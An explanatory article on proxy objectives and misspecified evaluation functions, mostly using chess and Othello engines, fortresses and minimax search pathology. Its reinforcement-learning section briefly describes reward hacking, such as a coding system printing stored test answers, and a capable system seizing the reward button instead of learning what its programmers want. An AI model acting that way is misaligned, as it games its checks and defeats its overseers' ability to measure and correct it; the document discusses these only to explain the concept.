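# Proxy objectives and misspecified evaluation functions in optimising systems

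## Proxies, goals and evaluation functions

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designer wants. A chess program counts pieces because nobody can work out mid-game who will win. Developers train a language model to give answers that human raters score highly, using the score as a proxy for quality. The substitution usually works. Problems start when the proxy and the designer's goal diverge and the system keeps increasing the proxy. The errors are then biased in one direction, and a stronger system can make them worse.

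The *goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. An *evaluation function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or output. An *optimiser* is any process that selects options by their score, such as a program searching through chess moves, the training of a neural network, or a person who generates fifty drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes most optimisation as choosing an option that scores highly under a function defined over a space of options.

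Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, express the same idea mathematically. The goal is a function G(*s*) that gives the true worth of each possible state *s* of a system, and the proxy is another function M(*s*). Whoever controls the system does not fully know G and so acts on M, in the simplest case by allowing only states where M(*s*) ≥ *c* for a chosen threshold *c*. Raising *c*, or generating more candidates and keeping only the best, increases the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the process selects for a high proxy score.

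Stronger selection makes a scoring rule's rare errors more likely to determine the result. Suppose a rule works well on essays except for one in a thousand, to which it gives a higher mark than any ordinary essay could get. Someone who picks the higher-scoring of two drafts will choose such an essay about 0.2% of the time. Someone who uses the same rule to pick the highest-scoring of a thousand drafts will choose one about 63% of the time.

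### Why designers settle for a proxy

Chess has a very clear goal, but programs still need a proxy for it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) noted that under best play every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. A function that gave the correct value for every position would be all a program needed, because the program could evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move with the best value.

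Some games have an evaluation function that correctly identifies who wins under best play. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The function counts the ones in each column when the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against best play; otherwise, that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three.

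Nobody has a rule like that for chess. Shannon estimated that about 30 legal moves at each turn, in games of about 40 moves a side, give some 10^120 lines of play. Without such a rule, a machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary of every position would need roughly 10^43 entries.

In chess, measuring the goal directly takes too much computation. Elsewhere it can take too much time, as when an expert would need an hour to check each of a million answers. In other settings, the outcome is known too late to guide decisions. A school may wait decades to learn whether its pupils got a good education, so it sets exams in the meantime. And sometimes nobody can state the goal precisely. Demski and Garrabrant name two main problems in giving a machine a goal. One is that "We don't know what we want", and the other is that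 optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

### Counting material

Shannon's substitute begins with the rule of thumb that chess players learn first. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The *material count* is one side's total minus the other's:

M = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′) + 3(N − N′) + (P − P′)

The plain letters stand for the number of queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns on one's own side, and the primed letters for the opponent's. Suppose White has a queen, a rook and five pawns, and Black has two rooks, a bishop and four pawns. White's total is 9 + 5 + 5 = 19 and Black's is 10 + 3 + 4 = 17, so the count is +2 for White and −2 for Black.

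Shannon also gave the king a value of 200, an arbitrary figure large enough to outweigh everything else, so that the count covers checkmate. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available legal move adds a tenth, so ten extra moves are worth a pawn. Shannon acknowledged that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that particular positions can probably contradict any of them. Many later programs replace the hand-written formula with a *value network*, a neural network trained to predict the outcome of a game from a position, but its prediction is still a proxy for the result.

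### From scores to a move

A program can use *minimax* search to choose a move by comparing the counts for the positions it could lead to. The program lists every move it could make, every reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth, and scores only the final positions. Then it works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, a position takes the lowest score among the positions it leads to, on the assumption that the opponent will pick that one. Where the program is to move, the position takes the highest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Shannon also warned against scoring a position in the middle of an exchange, such as when White's queen has just captured Black's and White is nine points up only until Black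 recaptures.

Only the order of the scores affects the choice. Doubling every piece value changes Shannon's three numbers to +2, −14 and −12, but White plays the same move. Adding 100 to each number or cubing each one also leaves the move unchanged, because taking the highest or lowest of a set of numbers depends only on which is larger. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation*, a reference page for chess programmers, accordingly gives comparing positions as the main purpose of the score.

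A score can be badly wrong and still pick the right option. If two options are truly worth 5 and 4, a rule that scores them 50 and 1 is far off on both but picks the better one, while a rule that scores them 4.4 and 4.5 is never off by more than 0.6 but picks the worse one. Similarly, a chess program that values a rook at 5 points and a queen at 9 will not trade two rooks for a queen. Raising the queen's value to 9.5 doesn't change that decision, but raising it to 11 does. *Misspecification* is therefore a mismatch between proxy and goal that changes which option comes out best, and the average size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to whether such a mismatch exists.

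The spacing of scores matters, as well as their order, when an optimiser ranks options by their average score over chance outcomes, as the training methods described below do. A certain score of 2 beats an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. Cubing every score keeps the individual scores in the same order, but the gamble then wins, with an average of 13.5 against 8. Doubling every score does not change the ranking.

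### Where the mismatch comes from

The simplest way to misspecify an evaluation function is to leave something out. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a set of course notes from the University of Vermont, calls the bare material count the naive approach and notes that it ignores, among other things, which pieces are under attack, which are unprotected, whether a rook stands on an open file, and how exposed the king is. Better piece values cannot fix this, because two positions with the same pieces get the same count whatever the values are, even if the king is safe in one and about to be mated in the other. An omission can create a *blind spot*, a class of cases in which the evaluation function always errs in the same direction.

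An evaluation can also contain the right features and weigh them badly. Shannon described the half-point for weak pawns and the tenth of a point for mobility as "merely the writer's rough estimate". If mobility is weighted too heavily, a program will give up a pawn for open lines that are worth less. Cafiero shows part of the evaluation code of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with its separate terms for threats, pawns, space and king, and remarks that much of such evaluation depends on the coefficients. Weights are at least easy to change if there are game results to tune them against.

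A proxy tuned to fit past cases can fail on new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how this happens when someone fits a simple curve to limited data. The fitted formula leaves out terms that are tiny within the observed range, and selection then moves the system to where those terms are large. Suppose the true worth of a quantity *x* is *x* − *x*²/100, and every past case had *x* between 0 and 5. Over that range *x* alone is never off by more than a quarter of a point, so it looks like a good proxy. An optimiser free to push *x* up to 100 will do so, and the true worth there is zero. The best choice was 50, where the true worth is 25. Checking the proxy more carefully against the old cases would hardly have helped, since they contain almost no sign of the problem. Tuning can also fail to reveal that a feature is missing. If king safety barely varied in the games that a programmer used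 for tuning, a count without it will look accurate.

### Reward and reward models

In *reinforcement learning*, a system takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the *reward*. Training makes actions that led to more total reward more likely. Reward is an evaluation function, and nearly always a proxy. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of programmers who give reward by pressing a button whenever the system does something they like. The programmers care about what the system did, but training depends only on the button presses. A capable enough system would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers wanted.

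People cannot judge every output of a large language model, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, often by asking which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* then scores outputs that no person has looked at. Its scores can be wrong because it predicts the judgements badly, or because it accurately predicts the judgements of people who were misled by a confident wrong answer. For some tasks, developers skip the reward model and use a mechanical check, such as tests that code must pass.

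*Reward hacking*, or gaming the score, means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A coding system that stores the expected answers to the tests and prints them has hacked its reward, whereas one that tries to write a working program and fails the tests has not. The term describes the result and implies nothing about what, if anything, the system intended.

### Goodhart's law

Concern about proxies is older than machine learning. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper as the first reference to what became *Goodhart's law*. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the law holds that a pattern found in past statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the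 purpose of control. The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about public statistics. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to some of its items. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Campbell reached the idea first and that Goodhart reached it independently.

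The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Her version claims more than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Chess supports only the weaker claim, since programs have maximised material for decades and, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, material is still the most significant part of a hand-written evaluation. The useful form of the law is that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone uses it as a target. How far and how fast this happens depends on the proxy, how strongly it is optimised, and the mechanism that weakens the link. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four such mechanisms.

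### Seeing the goal without the proxy

To show that a proxy has failed, an investigator needs a way to assess the goal independently of the proxy. This is easy in board games because the investigator can compare the program's earlier scores with the result of the game. In small games, or in chess endings with few pieces, a computer can calculate the exact value of every position, so the investigator can identify evaluation errors with certainty.

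Mathematical and conceptual work defines the goal explicitly. The divergence between proxy and goal is then certain within the model, but whether real systems resemble the model remains an open question. In training experiments, researchers often use a more trusted score as the goal, train on a score that is easier to obtain, and track both. This produces clean curves, but it relies on an assumption about how well the trusted score matches what people want.

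The goal given to a language model is usually an instruction in ordinary words, and someone has to judge whether the model followed it. Test designers make this easier by setting tasks where cheating is obvious to anyone who reads the record. Studies of automatic detectors need many of these judgements as labels, and any mistakes in the labels affect the results. Cheating is hardest to study in deployed systems, because the user may never have stated what they wanted, and investigators mostly see the cases blatant enough for somebody to notice.

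## Game records: where counting pieces misjudges a position

In Othello, two players fill an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. A program can count discs at any moment, but the current count is a poor proxy for who will win. Paul Rosenbloom called the obvious rule of capturing as many discs as possible on every move "a miserable failure". His report on the program Iago, *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (1981), goes through three simple ways of scoring a position, each of which goes wrong.

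### Three ways to count discs

A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between flip to the player's colour. No disc leaves the board. A player who has a legal move must make one, even if every option is bad, and a player who has none misses a turn.

In January 1981 Iago met The Moor, a program by David Levy and Kevin O'Connell, at a tournament for Othello programs in Santa Cruz. After 30 moves, half the usual length of a game, The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but it lost 51 to 13. Iago could flip the discs back, and The Moor had so few legal moves left that Iago could force it into bad ones. Rosenbloom thought The Moor probably did not maximise discs alone, but its play was close enough to that to illustrate the problem. The final disc count decides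 the winner, but the count after 30 moves was only a proxy for winning, and in this game it was misleading.

A less crude rule gives each square a weight. A disc in a corner earns a lot because the opponent can never recapture it. A disc diagonally next to a corner earns little because it usually lets the opponent take the corner. An early version of Iago used this rule in June 1980 at a tournament for people and programs. Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, beat it 43 to 21, making six moves in a row near the end while Iago had no legal move. But Iago won three games and lost only one against the five other programs, so the fault in its scoring barely showed except against a much stronger player.

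Even taking a corner can lose a player more than it gains. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Takuya Mimura took a corner on move 50. That secured his discs down one side of the board, but it let Jonathan Cerf secure two other sides and gain a corner. Cerf won 44 to 20. A fixed weight for the corner cannot reflect this damage, because it happened on other squares.

Although a big lead in discs can hurt a player, trying to have as few discs as possible can also fail. Rosenbloom gives a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39, so the fewest-discs rule rates Black as far ahead. But Black has only two legal moves, and both give White a corner. One such position is enough to show that the rule is fallible, though it is weaker evidence than the two tournament games, since it was picked to make a point and Rosenbloom had no direct experience with the strategy.

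### Why the number of available moves works better

Rosenbloom's own candidate for the middle of the game is *mobility*, the number of moves a player can choose from. A player with little mobility can be left with only bad moves, as The Moor was, or with none, as Iago was against Inoue. Inoue could then fill one square after another without a reply.

Mobility and the disc count often disagree because a legal move needs an empty square next to an enemy disc. A player who owns most of the discs therefore gives the opponent many possible targets and has few to attack. At Santa Cruz, the program Reversi Challenger built a wall of its own discs along the top of the board. It then had no moves in the upper half until Iago broke through, while Iago had many moves to choose from across the wall. Iago won 60 to 3. Having few discs usually goes with having many moves, so the fewest-discs rule is a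 rough stand-in for mobility, but it fails when the few discs are badly placed.

Mobility is also a proxy. Having ten legal moves doesn't help if all ten give up a corner, so Rosenbloom separates acceptable moves from unacceptable ones, though he admits that "acceptable" is hard to define rigorously. The later Iago combined several measures of mobility with a count of *stable* discs, which the opponent can never flip. It won all eight of its games at Santa Cruz, against a field of twenty programs. It also ran on a better computer than before, so the record doesn't prove that the new evaluation made the difference. But hardware didn't generally decide the results. The programs that finished second to seventh ran on microcomputers, and at the 1980 tournament the two worst programs looked seven or eight moves ahead on average, while the better ones looked only four or five.

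### Fortresses in chess

Counting pieces is further from the goal in chess, since checkmate ends the game whatever is left on the board. Shannon gave the familiar values of the pieces with the proviso "other things being equal". They are not equal in a *fortress*, where one side has more material but cannot break through, and the weaker side draws as long as it defends properly. Guid and Bratko (2012) reported in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* that the leading programs of the time typically failed to recognise fortresses and gave the stronger side a winning score.

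The best-known example is a position that the Penrose Institute published in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has four pawns. On the conventional values, Black leads by 33 points to 4. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still scored the position at −28 for White after five minutes, almost exactly the material difference of 29.

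The position is nevertheless a draw. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are wedged against each other and against White's pawns, so only the three bishops can move. The bishops all travel on dark squares and White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops have nothing to capture. They also cannot reach White's king if it steps only onto light squares, and it always has another light square to go to. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the rules give a draw. Two of White's pawns can capture a rook immediately, but every move except a king move to a light square loses, according to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023). A program that only counted pieces after its own next move would take a rook and free Black's trapped pieces.

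The puzzle is good evidence of what a chess score leaves out, but the Penrose Institute meant it to shed light on what is special about human thought. Roger Penrose, the physicist behind it, suspects that the brain uses quantum effects. The position is poor evidence for that because, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, nothing about it is beyond computation.

### What happens when the pieces change

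Zahavy and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, assembled 53 positions of this kind, including the Penrose position, many variants of it, and fortresses and blocked positions from other sources. A program passed a position if its score after searching was close to the true result, whether a win, a draw or a loss. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 passed 32%, Stockfish 15 passed 57%, and Crystal, a relative of Stockfish, passed 58%. With two minutes, the figures were 30%, 42% and 54%.

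The variants are more informative than the totals because they change one thing at a time while the correct answer stays a draw. The comments on them come from a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. In the table, the material lead is calculated using conventional piece values, and Black also has a king and the five original pawns throughout.

| Black's other pieces | Black's material lead | Stockfish's score, as Zahavy and colleagues describe it |
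|---|---|---|
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Draw (correct) |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Draw (correct) |
| Three rooks, three bishops | 25 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three more pawns | 26 | Draw (correct) |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four more pawns | 27 | Wrong |

In the last two rows, one extra pawn turned a correct score into a wrong one, which suggested to Zahavy and colleagues that there is "a material threshold" beyond which engines may become confused. No single threshold fits the whole table, because Stockfish handled a lead of 26 correctly in one position and got a lead of 22 wrong in another. The number of bishops fits the results better. Stockfish misjudged every position with two or more bishops, and with one bishop it failed only after the fourth extra pawn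 was added. This is probably because free bishops multiply the sequences of moves that a program has to examine before it can establish that none of them makes progress. Zahavy and colleagues make the same point about variants with still more bishops, which they expect to be harder to solve by calculation alone.

So the wrong evaluation probably comes from the material count, and whether the program can correct it depends on the size of the search. Another variant supports the claim about material. When Zahavy and colleagues gave White enough extra bishops to lead on material, in a position that was still a draw, Stockfish scored it as a win for White, so the error favours whichever side has more material.

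### From hand-written to learned evaluation

A hand-written evaluation contains only what its programmers thought of and managed to turn into numbers. Turning an idea into numbers can be harder than thinking of it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder. Shredder kept making a bad move, and Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player to explain what was wrong with it so that he could fix it. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

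A value network avoids this problem. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, predicts the result of a game from the board position as a number *v*. When the game ends with result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)². Nobody has to name the features that matter or choose their weights. Klein credits AlphaZero with sacrifices that ordinary engines had been unable to find, which brought a lasting positional advantage but no quick gain.

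Stockfish also moved away from hand-written piece values, but it kept its fast search. In 2020 it added a small neural network that it can update with little computation after each move, a design that came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to the Stockfish release notes, version 15.1 tied a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning instead of to one pawn. Stockfish also reports that version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. People no longer set the piece values, although the scores on screen still look like counts of pawns.

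The biggest repair was to let the worth of a piece depend on its surroundings. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece *x* in a position *P* as a difference between two engine scores:

v(*x*) = E(*P*) − E(*P* without *x*)

Researchers used Stockfish 17 to work out the value of more than 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games, then trained networks to predict those values. One kind of network received only the piece's type, colour and square, while another also received a summary of the whole board. Adding the summary cut the average error by 16%, from 0.78 pawns to 0.65. In one pair of positions, Black has a bishop on g7. It faces a solid chain of white pawns in the first position and is a key part of an attack in the second. The network with the board summary predicted values of 4.5 and 9.5 pawns for the two bishops, while the network without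 it predicted 5.4 for both.

The traditional piece values still hold on average. Tang and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind work that used AlphaZero's predictions to value a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.3, a rook at 5.6 and a queen at 9.5.

The labels in the PAWN study come from Stockfish, so they reflect Stockfish's valuation of each piece, including any mistakes. In the Penrose variants, Stockfish scored the position with one black bishop as a draw but scored the position with two wrongly. The formula above therefore gives the second bishop a large value, although its true value is zero because the game is a draw either way.

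*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a learned evaluation that responds to position over material. Monroe and Chalmers trained the large networks that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses to evaluate positions. In one game against Stockfish, Leela pushed a pawn that trapped a white rook and went on to win. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned in Black's favour only several moves later. Monroe and Chalmers then removed a white pawn, which improved Black's material count but made the trap impossible. Their largest network's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 40% to 17%.

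### Fortresses after the change

Engines with learned evaluation can still misjudge fortresses. In another game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish scored the drawn position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, roughly a 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, without any search, estimated a 76% chance of a draw and rated the only move that held the draw well above the others.

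Zahavy and colleagues found that AlphaZero also misjudged the Penrose position, which is a draw. Before any search, its network predicted a win for White, the side with four pawns. After searching, AlphaZero predicted a loss for White. The first error cannot come from counting pieces. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's self-play games had probably never included anything like these positions.

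They tested this by letting AlphaZero start half of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions. Its pass rate on the 53 positions rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. The same paper's comparison with other engines puts ordinary AlphaZero at 41 to 45% on this set, so the rise is better evidence than the starting point. When AlphaZero practised on 36 positions chosen at random, it passed 15 of the other 17. When the 17 test positions were the original Penrose position and its relatives, and that whole family was left out of practice, it passed 2. The network can learn fortresses, but it learned hardly any kinds that it hadn't practised.

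Newer versions of Stockfish have improved, but it is hard to tell by how much on fortresses. According to a summary of version 18 by Chess Analysis, a search feature called Correction History has improved the detection of stalemates and fortresses. The feature adjusts scores based on errors the search has already found in similar positions. The Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 46 Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19 over version 18. Those figures come from whole games, in which fortresses are a small part.

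Leela still had an edge here in recent games. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes one from April 2025 in which Stockfish scored its position as practically a certain win. Leela gave up its queen, closed every route into its camp, and drew after 132 moves. The size of the networks may matter more than a shortage of suitable training games. Leela's network had 190 million parameters in the +7 game, whereas Stockfish needs one small enough to run on millions of positions a second. A shortage of games is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Stockfish trains its networks on data from the Leela project.

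### When the wrong score still gives the right move

Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, was unimpressed by the Penrose puzzle. He wrote that engines show Black ahead by 25 to 31 pawns, but that any of them will hold the draw flawlessly when playing White. The explanation from Penrose's side, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), also grants that programs such as Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew.

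Friedel had seen the same thing in Hamburg in 1979, when CHESS 4.8, then the strongest chess program, played David Levy, the Scottish master who later co-wrote The Moor. The program reached an ending with a single pawn against Levy's queen, and its evaluation put it nine pawns behind. That ending is a known draw, because the defender can arrange to be stalemated if the queen takes the pawn. CHESS 4.8 contained no such knowledge, but it kept finding moves that avoided losing the pawn, and Levy could not win.

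The objection is partly right, since only the order of the scores affects which move the program picks. If every move that keeps the fortress scores −28 and every move that breaks it scores −35, the program keeps the fortress. The error affects all the good moves equally, so it doesn't change the choice.

The error in the piece count stops cancelling when a program has to compare a fortress with another kind of position. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai, Black was losing and offered his queen for a knight. Material was level before the exchange, at 20 points each, and after it White has a queen against a bishop, a lead of 6. But the exchange turns White's winning position into a draw, because Black can then seal the board.

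Petrosian, playing White, took the queen, and according to Guid and Bratko, every leading program of 2012 did the same. They found that the program Rybka scored the resulting fortress between 6.74 and 6.80 at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves (moves by one side). The misjudgement led to a draw, when White could have won with the slower plan of leaving the queen alone and walking the king and knight round to win a pawn.

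Conversely, counting pieces can make an engine miss a win that requires a sacrifice. In another of Guid and Bratko's positions, White breaks through an apparent fortress by giving up two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first of these pawn moves even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, which takes far longer, it ranked the winning move first at depth 17.

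An engine can lose a game by turning down a draw. Klein describes a 2008 game in which Rybka had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in a locked position. Rybka could have drawn by repeating moves, but a draw scores zero and its position scored higher. It avoided the repetition, eventually made a bad move to do so, and lost. CHESS 4.8 had taken a similar risk against Levy. After a restart, a wrong entry made the program treat itself as the much stronger player, so it turned down a draw by repetition and played a weak pawn move that gave Levy winning chances, which he didn't take.

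A program can correctly judge that it is winning and still only draw. Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated program of 2006, gave 4.92 to every winning position with a king and rook against a lone king whenever it searched four or more half-moves deep. That score is close to the value of a rook, and it stayed the same however far away mate was. In 100 simulated endings against perfect defence, the program searching ten half-moves ahead failed to win 19 because it ran into the fifty-move limit. When it searched only two half-moves ahead, its scores did vary, and it won every game. Guid and Bratko used unchanging scores to detect fortresses, positions where the side with less material can hold a draw. In a won position, the score normally rises as the program looks further ahead, so a high score that stops rising suggests the position may be a draw. The scores of two engines levelled off in all twelve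 fortresses they tested.

Engines may have lost more points in positions with locked pawn chains than in fortresses. Devangshu Datta, in a chess column for Business Standard, agreed that engines usually find the best moves in fortresses despite scoring them wrongly. He thought they failed in positions with locked pawn chains, where players build up slowly on opposite sides of the board and the engine shows near equality until one side suddenly wins.

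### How often it matters

These positions can't be used to estimate how often engines misjudge positions in ordinary play. Chess players composed or collected most of Zahavy and colleagues' positions to trick computers, and Monroe and Chalmers picked their games to show what Leela's network could do. Stockfish 15's pass rate of 57% on such a set shows that it had a weakness, but not that it misjudges 43% of the positions a player is likely to meet.

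On more ordinary puzzles, the same engine solved over 99% in two large collections, but that figure overstates its accuracy because Stockfish had verified the solutions. Tournament records are a better guide because nobody chose the positions for their difficulty. The blog My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47 in a 100-game match against Leela in the leading computer championship. Two of the early draws were fortresses with a rook against a queen, and in one of them Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while. The blogger says very large disagreements between the two engines have been quite rare in recent finals. Stockfish has since won its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

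Disagreement between engines is only a rough measure of how often they misjudge positions, since both can be wrong together, and a draw doesn't show whether either side could have won. In the April 2025 game, for instance, Leela's queen sacrifice may have worked no matter what Stockfish did by then. A proper estimate would need a random sample of positions with known values, but exact values are known only for endings with few pieces. The frequency of misjudgements also depends on the opponent. Iago's weighted squares did well against other programs but failed against Inoue, and Go programs that beat every human in ordinary play have lost to opponents who searched for their weaknesses.

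## Search studies: when looking further ahead corrects or magnifies a bad evaluation

Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another black pawn defends. A program that looks one half-move ahead scores the capture at +1 and plays it. A program that looks two half-moves ahead also finds the recapture, scores the queen's move at −8 and plays something else. Both programs use the same piece values, but the second avoids the blunder because it counts the material after the recapture. Search corrects errors of this kind so well that, as Nau (1982) observed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, the most successful chess programs of the time searched as deeply as they could, even if this meant using a less accurate evaluation.

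### Losses beyond the horizon

A fixed-depth search does not account for anything after its last half-move. In the 1970s Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, described the *horizon effect*, in which a program plays delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss past the point where the search stops.

Suppose a chess program is playing White, its bishop has no escape, and Black needs one quiet move to attack the bishop and another to take it. A search of four half-moves covers a white move, the attack, a second white move and the capture, so White's ordinary moves all score −3. But White can push a pawn to threaten a rook. Black takes the pawn, White makes another move, Black attacks the bishop, and the search stops with a score of −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn, then loses the bishop anyway and ends up four points down instead of three.

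*Quiescence search* reduces the problem by continuing past the fixed depth until the sequence of captures ends. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) gives the usual rules for chess. The program tries every capture, and it accepts the current material count if the side to move has no capture that improves on it. With these rules, a search of one half-move is enough to reject the queen's capture of the pawn. In the bishop example, a search of five half-moves exposes the pawn sacrifice, while a plain search would need six. But White could hide the loss again by offering a second pawn.

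Beal attributes the success of capture search to the fact that it stops where two scores agree, one from evaluating the position directly and one from looking a half-move further. If each score is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. In a fortress, however, the errors are not independent. The material count makes the same error before and after each move, so agreement between the two scores is no evidence that they are right.

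### How deeper search can make decisions worse

In some games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions worse, an effect now called *game-tree pathology*. Beal and Nau discovered it independently in about 1980, when almost everyone who wrote game programs believed that deeper search improved decisions. Beal had set out to calculate how much minimax improves on the raw evaluation. His model assumed that every position is either won or lost and offers the same number of moves, and that the evaluation is wrong at random in a small share of positions. Each extra half-move of search multiplied the error rate by 1.24 in games with 2 moves per position, by 2.37 with 20 and by 2.82 with 40. With 20 moves, searching three half-moves ahead turns an error rate of 0.1% into about 1.3%.

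Minimax can magnify evaluation errors because it takes the highest or lowest score at each level. Suppose the program is to move and has five options, all of which lose, and the evaluation function wrongly scores each as a win with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Because the program takes the highest score, one false win makes the position look won. The probability of at least one false win is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

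One half-move earlier, the opponent chooses the move, so minimax takes the lowest score. If all five of the opponent's moves lead to positions like the one above, the program misses its loss only if it scores all five wrongly. The probability of that is 0.41^5, or about 0.012, so minimax removes most of the error. If only one of the five moves leads to such a position, and the program correctly scores the other four as wins for itself, the probability of missing the loss stays at 0.41.

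Searching further ahead can magnify evaluation errors when all of the opponent's moves are losing. Suppose the opponent has five moves, and the program has five replies to each, only one of which wins. If the evaluation function misjudges each resulting position independently with probability 0.1, the program will mistake the position after any given opponent move for a loss with probability 0.1 × 0.9^4, or about 0.066. One such mistake makes the position before the opponent's move look lost too, so the probability of error there is about 0.29. If all five replies to each move won, it would be about 0.00005.

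Search reduces error where the player to move has several good moves and increases it where every move is bad. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, calculated the effect for positions with two moves. An evaluation error of 10% becomes 1% if both moves win, 9% if one does and 19% if neither does. They point out that any game worth playing must contain positions where every move loses, since otherwise one side could never win. Every such game therefore has positions where looking one half-move further makes the score less reliable, even if deeper search helps overall.

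### Pearl's game

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, invented a simple game for studying the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of random 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If that square holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Each square is a 1 with probability 0.382, which gives both players a reasonable chance on a board of any size.

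The obvious evaluation is to count the 1s, much as a chess program counts pieces. This proxy is sensible and gets much more accurate towards the end of the game. A player who looks one move ahead and compares the counts picks the winning half 62% of the time with 13 moves left and 95% with 3 left.

Nau calculated how often minimax would pick the winning half when the other half loses. With 5 moves left, searching three moves deep instead of one raised the figure from 85% to 89%. With 13 moves left, searching deeper lowered the figure until the search came within one move of the end, when minimax always chose correctly. Nau then built a second version with the same moves and evaluation, but in which neighbouring positions have similar strength. He gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and made a final square a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it added up to more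 than zero. The table gives the share of correct choices with 13 moves left, from Nau (1983), *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 94.7% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 98.6% |

A player searching to depth 11 in the original game would do almost as well by tossing a coin. The effect of deeper search also depends on the number of options. In Pearl's game with 7 moves left, going from depth 1 to depth 5 raised accuracy from 76% to 81% when players cut the board into two pieces, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when they cut it into five. Nau also proved that, for a broad class of games and evaluations, pathology is unavoidable once there are enough moves to choose from. Deeper search makes it more likely that every move gets the same top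 score, which forces the program to choose at random.

### Why ordinary chess escapes

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so the models must leave something out. Nau's two versions of the game suggest that the missing factor is the similarity between neighbouring positions. One chess move changes little, so a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. When many positions are true wins and the evaluation mistakes some of them for losses, those errors tend to cancel, as in the example with five winning replies.

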